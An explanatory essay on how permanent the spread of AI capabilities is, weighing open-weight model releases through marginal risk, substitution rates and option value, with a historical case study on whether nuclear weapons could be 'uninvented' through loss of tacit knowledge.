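# How permanent the diffusion of AI capabilities really is

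## What spreads when an AI capability spreads, and why it is called irreversible

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finding a security flaw in a program. Usually one company or laboratory has it first, and diffusion is its spread to others through deliberate release, leaks, theft, copying, or independent development. Many researchers consider diffusion irreversible because nobody can recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. Some go further and argue that a release can take a choice away from the people who come later. How far either claim holds depends on what has spread and what "permanent" means.

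### Training, release and access

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes an input, such as a passage of text turned into numbers, combines it with billions of its own numbers, called weights, and produces an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and uses a program to adjust the weights to reduce the error. The trained weights are stored as a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, states that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

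Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its date) may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, to train, but only a single cluster of a few GPUs to run. Anyone who obtains the model file can therefore run the model without paying to train it.

Most people who use a leading model have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's machines and never receive the model file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls this gives the provider, which can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model for every user at once. The developer can do none of these things with a copy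 that someone has downloaded.

In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the model's weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a strict definition, which requires the developer to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units the model processes), a full account of the model's design, and enough code to run it on any input. Developers often withhold the training data and training code, so specialists tend to avoid calling these models "open source". Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are all freely available. The important threshold for permanence is the point at which outsiders can hold the weights themselves.

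A capability can spread even if a model's weights stay private. One way is distillation, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter with many signatories, defines as using one model's outputs to help train or improve another. The second model acquires some of the first's abilities without access to its weights. Weights can also be stolen, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case.

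### Four things that can spread

A working AI capability depends on weights, methods, skilled people and hardware, which differ greatly in how hard they are to copy.

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI capability to spread. Barnett estimates that the top open models are around one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The copy is exact, and the original stays where it was. Multiple copies exist even before a model is released, because developers run many instances on different chips during training and save snapshots along the way.

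Written methods (papers, code, training recipes) also cost almost nothing to copy once published, but they have different uses from weights. An organisation that has only another company's weights can use them and fine-tune them, which means training them further on its own data. It cannot readily rebuild the model with a different mixture of data or a different design. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open AI search systems, warns that such an organisation may find itself in a "dead end" if the original developer stops releasing new versions. Methods let people build new models, and better methods make this cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Over three years, the low figure gives a 27-fold drop and the high one a 216,000-fold drop, so it is much clearer that the compute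 needed is falling than how fast it is falling.

Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that written instructions do not convey, such as sensing when a training run is going wrong or knowing which data to throw out. People acquire it largely by working alongside others who have it, and they take it with them when they leave. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed for a secret programme. Barnett adds that AI systems able to do the research themselves would make controls on human researchers far less effective.

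AI capabilities also depend on chips, which can't be copied the way files can. Each one has to be manufactured, and a small number of plants make virtually all the high-end ones. This can be a barrier even when a model's weights are published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and technical expertise, and infer that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. How long the hardware barrier lasts depends on hardware prices.

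So weights and published methods can be copied almost for free, but the same doesn't necessarily hold for the capability as a whole. People who talk loosely about irreversibility often assume it does.

### The irreversibility premise

The irreversibility premise is the claim that nobody can take a capability back once it has diffused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) makes this claim most plainly for AI, stating that once a developer has released them, "model weights cannot be recalled." It explains that hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual malicious users. But a motivated person can still get the model if anyone has stored it locally or uploaded it elsewhere, so there is no "wholesale rollback of all existing copies." Flaws are also harder to correct in an open model, because its developer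 can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, while the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

A recall would also have to reach the models and software built from the original, since deleting the original file would leave them untouched. Toh and Jain describe how users fine-tune a released model, merge it with others, compress it for cheaper machines, build it into other software and upload the results, often without the developer's knowledge.

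Few people dispute any of this, even among those who want more open releases. Microsoft and its co-signatories, who argue against prohibiting open weights, concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." Tse and colleagues wrote their framework with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. They call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who take a more cautious position, write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button."

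The idea is older than the debate over weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." His *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) centres on a thought experiment in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Even after civilisation collapses, survivors remember the method and pass it down, and if they forget it, physicists rediscover it as soon as they resume their research. Memory and rediscovery are separate mechanisms, and rediscovery needs no surviving copy.

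The AI version of the premise is narrower than Bostrom's. It rules out only that a developer or government could eliminate a capability by deliberately recalling every copy, and the case for this looks close to conclusive for any widely downloaded model. A capability can still disappear if the copies degrade, people lose the ability to run them, or nobody cares about them in thirty years.

### From copies to lost choices

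Foreclosure is the removal of an option that later people would otherwise have had. The fact that nobody can recall the copies doesn't establish foreclosure without a further argument, and the most developed one is Barnett's. It concerns major governments' option to restrain AI development if they come to think its risks unacceptable. In Barnett's plan, they would cap the size of training runs, which they can police because big runs need big clusters of chips. People could go on running existing models, provided those models are harmless enough. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments must police running as well as training, and such a model would very likely fit on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring. If its weights are public, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible, and governments would then have lost the option to restrain AI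 development.

Barnett sorts fifteen such pathways by how hard they would be to reverse and rates five "almost impossible", including the release of catastrophically dangerous models and continued algorithmic progress. The spread of hardware is rated only "difficult". Developing a dangerous model without releasing it is also rated "almost impossible" to reverse, because no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. On this account, much of the irreversibility arises during development, and release adds to it.

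Barnett's argument also applies only to "catastrophically dangerous" models. These are models that can cause catastrophic harm, models that can substantially help to build ones that do, and models that someone could modify into either kind. This class is broad, but it does not include every open-weight release, and Barnett's reasoning does not show that publishing an ordinary model puts later governments at any disadvantage.

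Barnett writes of future governments, which might mean governments five years from now. The duty to later generations comes from a different literature. In 1989 the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss proposed a principle of conservation of options. As the National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) summarises it, each generation should conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that it does not unduly restrict its successors' options. *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023), an expert statement of human rights law, includes the development or use of AI systems that threaten those rights among the possible violations by states. It places the burden of proof on whoever undertakes the risky conduct, and the burden is heavier when the threat is harder to remedy. Neither text discusses the release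 of model weights. The claim that publishing weights wrongs later generations by foreclosing their choices combines a fact about copies with Barnett's argument about control and Brown Weiss's principle about options, and each step connecting them can fail separately.

One reply is that holding back keeps both options open. Anthony Aguirre makes this argument about building smarter-than-human AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025): if humanity declines for now, going further later "continues to be ours to pursue." The asymmetry that Tse and colleagues describe supports the same advice about weights. The argument is good, but a closed model can also be lost. If its owner deletes it or goes bankrupt, later people no longer have the option of opening it. Withholding access in the meantime matters too. Tse and colleagues warn that without open release, communities in developing regions would find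 participation in AI development "foreclosed", and *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes a right that would oblige societies both to give present-day citizens equitable access to AI and to safeguard the environmental and infrastructural conditions that future generations will need. Özcan and colleagues worry that careless releases today might "foreclose the possibility of safe openness tomorrow." An appeal to later people's options can't settle the matter unless it specifies which options and whose they are.

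### Three senses of "permanent"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three conditions.

A model is permanent in the sense of *survival* if at least one complete copy continues to exist. The irreversibility premise is easiest to defend in this sense, since one copy on a neglected hard drive is enough.

An AI capability is permanent in the sense of *use* if someone can still run the model. That takes suitable hardware, software that works on it, and people who know how to combine the two. Who can run the model also matters, because one that only a national laboratory can run has not spread very far.

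A capability is permanent in the sense of *difference* if having it still lets someone do what they otherwise could not, given everything else that exists. Bengio and colleagues describe a related idea, marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose to society. They warn that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

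The difference a release makes can fade for two reasons, with opposite implications for later people. The first is better defence. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes the damage tolerable (or when technological regress puts the weapon out of reach), and a forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, argues that at some much higher level of biodefence the biological risks of open models "would fully go away." Later people would then regain their safety even though every copy survives. The second reason is that substitutes arrive. The old release then no longer matters, but the capability is as available as ever, and that release alone is not responsible for any choice later people have lost.

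An invented case shows how a model can be permanent in one sense but not in others. Suppose a company called Heron publishes a model in 2026, in a compressed format that only one maker's chips can read, along with a program that runs it and a short paper on the design. In 2060, three national libraries still hold intact copies of the file. The chips went out of production decades ago, and the last working boards have failed. The paper left out the details of the compression, and the engineers who knew them are dead. Nobody can recall the model or run it, so it is permanent only in the sense that it survives. Because the file survives, a patient team could try to work out the format and run the model on new machines. Success would restore use, but it would not change what anyone can do if ordinary phones by then run models that do everything Heron's did.

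## Arguments about how long a release matters

Suppose one company publishes a model in January and a rival publishes an equally good one in June. From June onwards, everyone who downloaded the first model could have had the same capability without it, so the January release changed what people could do for five months, even though its copies may survive for centuries. If most releases are like this, foreclosure claims are overstated. Anyone who says that a release in 2026 took a choice away from people in 2060 would have to show that nothing else would have taken it away in the meantime.

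### Marginal risk

This objection comes from an earlier debate about how dangerous open-weight models are. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. For example, a language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but it adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

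Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that would exist without open models, and describes the defences that would exist without them. The analyst then gives evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, but added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

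"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It rated the risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers had already used automated tools to do this for years. The risk was considerable for faked sexual images, because people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone or laptop. The researchers expected these assessments to change as models and defences improved.

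Companies have since taken up the idea. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, at least six of which refer to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models that already existed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks.

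### A model of access with and without a release

Marginal risk compares two situations at one moment. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds the question of how long withholding a model delays access to a capability. If the developer keeps its model closed, someone who wants the capability may still get a substitute by building or stealing one, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for another company's release. Commey assumes that substitutes arrive at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years, and a person who has already waited three years can expect to wait as much longer as one who has just started. When several routes are open at once, their rates add, so a rate of 0.20 a year for theft and 0.75 for rival releases would give a λ of 0.95.

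The chance that the person still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). A release supplies the capability immediately, with a usefulness that Commey calls q. After t years, the release still adds q for anyone who would otherwise have no substitute and nothing for everyone else, so on average it adds q·e^(−λt).

The total is the sum over all years, with later years discounted at a rate ρ. Access that starts today and never ends is worth 1/ρ years. Commey shows that access through substitutes alone is worth λ/[ρ(λ+ρ)] years. The difference, 1/(λ+ρ), is the total that the release adds per unit of usefulness.

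In Commey's baseline, substitutes reach a sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, at a rate of 0.95 a year. At that rate, 39% of the access added by the release remains after one year, 15% after two and under 1% after five. With a discount rate of 0.05, the release adds one year's worth of access in total, compared with 20 years' worth if no substitute ever came.

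| Substitution rate (λ) | Average wait | Addition left after 1 year | Addition left after 5 years | Total, with ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% | 0.9% | 1.0 year's worth |
| 0.70 | 1.4 years | 50% | 3% | 1.3 years' worth |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 82% | 37% | 4.0 years' worth |
| 0 | no substitute ever | 100% | 100% | 20 years' worth |

So a release can be impossible to recall and still have only 5% of the effect that a naive reading of "permanent" implies. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends a good deal on the inputs.

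People differ in the rate at which they would find a substitute without the release. Commey's baseline for distributed defenders, such as the many volunteers who maintain open software, is 0.70, slower than the adversary's. Opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and use whatever is easy to get, may have a rate near zero, in which case they gain almost the full usefulness of the release. The long-run effect of a release therefore depends mostly on the people who would have waited longest, and an average rate can understate it. If half the users have a rate of 0.95 and half have no prospect of a substitute, half of the total addition remains after five years, but a calculation using the average rate of 0.475 would give 9%.

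The effect of a release depends on how useful the model is to each side, as well as how quickly each side finds substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defender (2 a year against 0.5) but gets five times as much use from the model. After one year, the release still adds slightly more for the adversary (0.68) than for the defender (0.61).

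Commey also assumes that each actor's substitute arrives independently, which rules out common shocks. This assumption fits open-weight models poorly, because a single rival release gives everyone a substitute on the same day, including opportunists who had no other way to get one. The rate at which opportunists obtain substitutes is near zero only while no other developer releases one.

The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are illustrative inputs, and Commey doesn't present them as estimates of anything. Six quantities that the model needs remain unmeasured:

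- how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders of different kinds take, and what it costs them, to get one they can legally use;
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into tested protection that is actually in place;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra defensive work broader access would produce, and whether the capability converts more cheaply into attack or protection;
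- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own machines.

Researchers have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, but that lag only shows when someone publishes a comparable model, not when a particular hospital or criminal gang can use it.

The model is not a general argument for release either. The shrinking factor also applies to benefits, since a defender who would soon have had a substitute gains little from an early release. Commey compares four policies, including early access for selected defenders, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model under the provider's control is the best policy in 18% of them. That share falls to 8% with narrower ranges of assumptions and rises to 32% with wider ones, so it mainly reflects the ranges chosen.

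### Why substitution is not decay

The main reply to the substitution argument accepts the formula but distinguishes two reasons a release's addition can shrink. That addition is the gap between access with the release and access without it. The gap can close because people lose the capability (decay) or because access without the release catches up (substitution). The table compares the two at the same rate of 0.95. In the decay columns, no substitute ever arrives, and users gradually lose the ability to run the model.

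| Years after release | Substitution: access with release | Substitution: access without it | Decay: access with release | Decay: access without it | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 61% | 39% | 0% | 39% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The last column is the same in both cases, but a government that wants to restrain the capability in year five regains that choice only in the case of decay, because almost nobody still has the capability. After substitution, everybody has it, and almost everybody would have had it without the release. Substitution can clear one developer of having foreclosed the choice, but only because others would have foreclosed it a little later. A high λ therefore makes it harder to keep the option open.

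A single developer may still be responsible for harm from a release even if that harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death that all of them helped to cause. The example shows that "it would have happened anyway" is not always accepted as a legal defence, though nobody has established that the same rule applies to publishing model weights.

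A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral version of this complaint, that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. A commenter replied with a calculation. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% for two developers and 72% for one, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The commenter's figures are invented and concern development, not release, but the same pattern applies to release. When any one of several actors could cause an outcome alone, each can have a small marginal effect on a very large total risk.

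Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, twenty successive models could multiply the risk by about 2.7. Whether anyone notices depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. If new models are compared only with those already available, each can look safe while the cumulative risk keeps growing.

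A rival's model may not be a real substitute for a company's own. Williams and colleagues set out conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without increasing misuse. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. Models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination, in which case a second release adds to the danger of the first.

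The substitution argument is right that if one developer cannot influence the others, holding back will not preserve the choice for long. The replies to it therefore don't establish the strong foreclosure claim about a single release, but they do show that the argument can't be applied to each developer in turn to conclude that nobody has closed anything off.

### Effects that outlast an obsolete model

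A release can also have effects that continue after a better model has replaced the released one. The most direct are lasting harms done before then. Commey accounts for these by subtracting a separate one-time term for losses tied to the persistence of the weights, which does not shrink with λ. Suppose a group with the model would cause some irreparable harm at a rate of 0.05 a year, and would otherwise have found a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year. The chance that the harm occurs before the group would have found a substitute is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95), or 5%.

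That 5% needs a qualification because the substitute would have carried the same danger, so some of the harm would have happened anyway, only later. That harm is fully attributable to the release only if something would have prevented it later, such as a vaccine or a software fix that was still a year away. Early access therefore does the most lasting damage when defences are improving quickly.

The faked images that Kapoor and colleagues discuss are a further problem for the substitution argument. They point out that even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released. A newer model that generates better images but refuses to make these fakes is no substitute for this purpose. An old release could therefore remain the best available tool for one kind of abuse long after other users had stopped using it.

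A release can also speed up the arrival of its own substitutes. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that developers can build on them and so need less computing power, money and time for new applications, some of which may do the same job as the original. Commey notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek raised the rate at which several kinds of actor could get an adequate substitute for other developers' models when it published its R1 reasoning model and six smaller distilled models in January 2025.

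This makes λ easy to overestimate. It should be the rate at which rivals would have caught up if the developer had withheld the model, but the rate observed after publication may be higher because the publication helped them. If the observed rate is 0.95 but the rate without the release would have been 0.45, the release adds a total of two years' worth of access rather than one. The error grows over a long series of releases, where each helps produce the next and the last is then cited as proof that the first hardly mattered.

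Finally, people come to depend on what they have built. *International AI Safety Report* observes that the frameworks of companies that release open-weight models often become industry standards that shape later development, citing Meta's Llama models as an example. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures across all of them. Kapoor and colleagues compare this dependence to the widespread use of the same processor families, which let the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affect a large share of the world's computers. They expect open models to reduce the problem somewhat because users can modify them in different ways.

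The evidence for dependence is weaker than the evidence for harm. People clearly build on released models, but it is less clear how hard they would find it to switch, and dependence removes a choice only if switching is hard. Some dependence is also a reason to keep models available. Scientists repeating an experiment need the model the original researchers used, and Kapoor and colleagues note that companies with closed models regularly retire them.

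### The value of waiting

Environmental economists have long studied how much the duration of a loss should affect a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined choices that nobody can undo, such as whether to develop wild land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. If the planners will later learn more about what the forest is worth, they can use that knowledge only if they haven't already built the road. A planner who compares only average benefits will therefore build too often.

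*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a formula for what such a comparison leaves out, called option value or quasi-option value. It is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the result of the best choice made on averages alone. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

An invented example applies this to model weights. A developer can publish a model now or wait a year while it runs tests. Publishing now brings benefits of 10 during that year. At the end of the year, the tests will show whether the model is harmless or dangerous, and the probability that it is harmless is 80%. A harmless model brings further benefits of 40 once it is public. A dangerous one causes a loss of 20 a year, starting at the end of the test year, for as long as the loss lasts. To keep the sums short, discounting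 at 5% also starts then, so a two-year loss counts as 1.9 years' worth and a permanent one as 20.

If the developer waits, it publishes the model only if it is harmless and expects 0.8 × 40 = 32. It never incurs the loss, so how long the loss would last makes no difference. If the developer publishes now, it expects 10 + 32, minus 20% of the loss. The loss is 38 if it lasts two years and 400 if it is permanent.

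| How long the loss lasts | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait but learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 34.4 | 32 | 24.4 |
| For ever | −38 | 32 | 0 |

For the same model, odds and yearly damage, publishing now is better by 2.4 if the loss lasts two years, but waiting is better by 70 if the loss is permanent. The two options break even if the loss lasts about two years and eight months.

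The last column is for a developer that waits without testing, learns nothing and must still decide on averages. That developer would publish the model after a year in the two-year case and never publish it in the permanent case. Option value, the difference between the last two columns, rises from 7.6 to 32 as the loss becomes permanent. In the two-year case it's positive but smaller than the 10 lost by waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this value of learning for someone who has held back from the net value of holding back. People easily confuse the two when they appeal to "option value".

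Waiting has no option value if the developer will learn nothing, as the OECD explains in *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide for economists who assess public projects. The guide also warns that delay can do irreversible harm. A government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can't recover, but it may get warming that it can't reverse. Similarly, a developer that withholds a medical model for a year may be too late for some patients. The size of the effect is also an empirical question. The guide describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than correctly estimating the forest's ordinary value.

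Economists have also argued over how general the result is. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Later work suggested that it often fails when a decision-maker can invest any amount and benefits are nonlinear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the exceptions are fewer than they seemed and probably of little practical importance. Publishing a complete set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result fits it fairly well, but gradually widening access to a hosted model is a choice of degree.

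Real losses are rarely easy to classify as temporary or permanent. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree that depends partly on whether an effect would "fade by default" and partly on whether people could undo it if they tried. The discount rate also affects how much permanence matters. Commey uses 0.35, at which a permanent loss counts as much as only 2.9 years of undiscounted loss. If everything else in the example stays the same, the advantage of waiting then drops from 70 to about 1.4. Discounting that steeply means largely deciding in advance that permanence is unimportant, so someone who cares about choices in 2060 can't use such a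 rate.

Which row of the table applies also depends on who is deciding. If a single developer's rivals will publish the same capability in two years, the loss caused by its own decision lasts two years, and the first row favors publishing. If every developer reasons this way, the capability spreads and stays available, and together they cause the loss in the second row. A government or an agreement that could bind all of them should use the second row, since its decision would determine whether the substitutes arrive at all. But if a developer outside its reach would publish in two years regardless, the first row applies again.

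## Case history: could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Bostrom's claim that people can invent but not un-invent was made earlier about nuclear weapons. One group of American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished." In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh published a paper arguing that nuclear weapons might be uninvented after all. The paper is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

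MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. Much of the explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons is already public, and short of a social catastrophe it will stay public. Tacit knowledge lasts only as long as people practise it and teach it to others. If building a bomb takes both, then after a long enough break in the work (they suggest two generations), a country's diagrams and instructions would no longer be enough. The country could still make the weapon, but it would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this loss uninvention. The capability would not be permanent in the sense of use, even though the documents would be permanent in the sense of survival.

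### What states could do with the documents

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 to design the first nuclear bombs, the basic idea was already known. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be easy once there was enough nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Some of the growth came from an extra job the laboratory took on, but much came from engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

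To see whether those problems only had to be solved once, MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at countries that started with written solutions. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. The Soviet team decided to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

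Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual from memory after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946. An early plan for British atomic research provided for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 there were more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone. The British took five years to test a bomb, and it differed significantly from the one they had set out to copy.

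The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years taken | Contact with earlier designers | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |
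| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain | Uncertain |

France seems to have worked out its own design, yet it took five years, the same as Britain, which had the original design and some of the people behind it. American officials said that Pakistan received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master part of it. One of those officials said that having a design doesn't mean a country can build the weapon on the first try.

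These durations are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table had to produce its own fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) while it worked on the design, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Funding and urgency also varied widely. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit both points and decline to estimate the task in months or years.

The test results also fit poorly with the claim that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. If that knowledge were very hard to acquire, some newcomers should have failed at the first attempt, but the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded. The conspicuous failures came from Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down but had no successful test until 1955. Livermore had deliberately tried something different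 from what Los Alamos had done, so its failures are not good evidence that it lacked tacit knowledge.

The record shows fairly clearly that a description of the bomb saved later teams much less work than one would expect. It is less clear whether the knowledge they lacked was tacit. Some of it may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering that the physicists didn't have. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from the history that the missing knowledge was tacit, but only tentatively, because the historians they relied on had not been studying that question.

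### What the designers said they knew

For the second half of the evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories about how they worked. By the late 1980s, designers relied on simulation programs with 100,000 to a million lines of code, which ran on the fastest computers in the world. If anyone could make the knowledge behind a technology fully explicit, these laboratories should have been able to do so.

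The weapons designers said that computer programs had not replaced their judgment. One estimated that the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. The designers still had to use what they called judgment to decide what to approximate and which results to believe. One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but found that he couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic."

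New designers learned judgment by working with older ones, who reviewed their proposals and rejected most of them. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the figure nearer seventy. If no one new had been recruited, most of them would have retired within a decade or two.

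The factories had a similar problem, because documents never specified every detail of manufacture and workers learned to fill the gaps. Two weapons built to the same design at different times could therefore differ, and a designer had to judge whether the difference mattered.

An earlier pause in testing suggests that this judgment can become overconfident when nothing checks it. From 1958 the United States stopped testing for three years. Some senior people left, and the interviewees recalled that those who stayed came to trust their programs more and more. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal.

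Many of the designers who gave this testimony had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge, since they opposed a ban on nuclear tests partly because they said their judgment depended on testing. But the minority who supported a ban also agreed that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that the programs were enough. A better reason for caution is that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, so their experience is weaker evidence about simple weapons.

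### How far the argument goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge has played a significant part in designing nuclear weapons, and that losing it would make rearmament considerably harder than people assume. They don't conclude that rearmament would be impossible.

One objection is that later countries can buy what earlier ones had to learn. Iraq tried to do this in a programme that seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had ample money, a thorough collection of published research, relevant software and a good deal of equipment from Western companies, but by 1991 it had neither enough fissile material nor a settled design. An Israeli air raid on a reactor in 1981 explains part of the delay, and experts disagree about how close Iraq had come. But inspectors found that the programme's main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, as one would expect if purchased equipment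 doesn't replace skill.

A more serious qualification is that anyone who tried to reinvent nuclear weapons would know that they work, which nobody knew in 1942. This knowledge needs no training to pass on, and it has influenced earlier programmes. The Soviet Union ran a modest research effort until 1945 and an all-out programme afterwards, and Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade French officials that a country of their size could build nuclear weapons. Scientists in later programmes also knew which approaches had succeeded and could skip the rest.

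Relevant skills also survive outside weapons laboratories. The nuclear power industry trains people to handle the same materials, and some conventional military and civilian work overlaps with the rest of what nuclear weapons work requires. All of these people would keep using their skills under a ban on nuclear weapons work.

Tacit knowledge may matter less after the first bomb, too. Four countries followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them took less time than the Americans' seven years, including China, which took three years.

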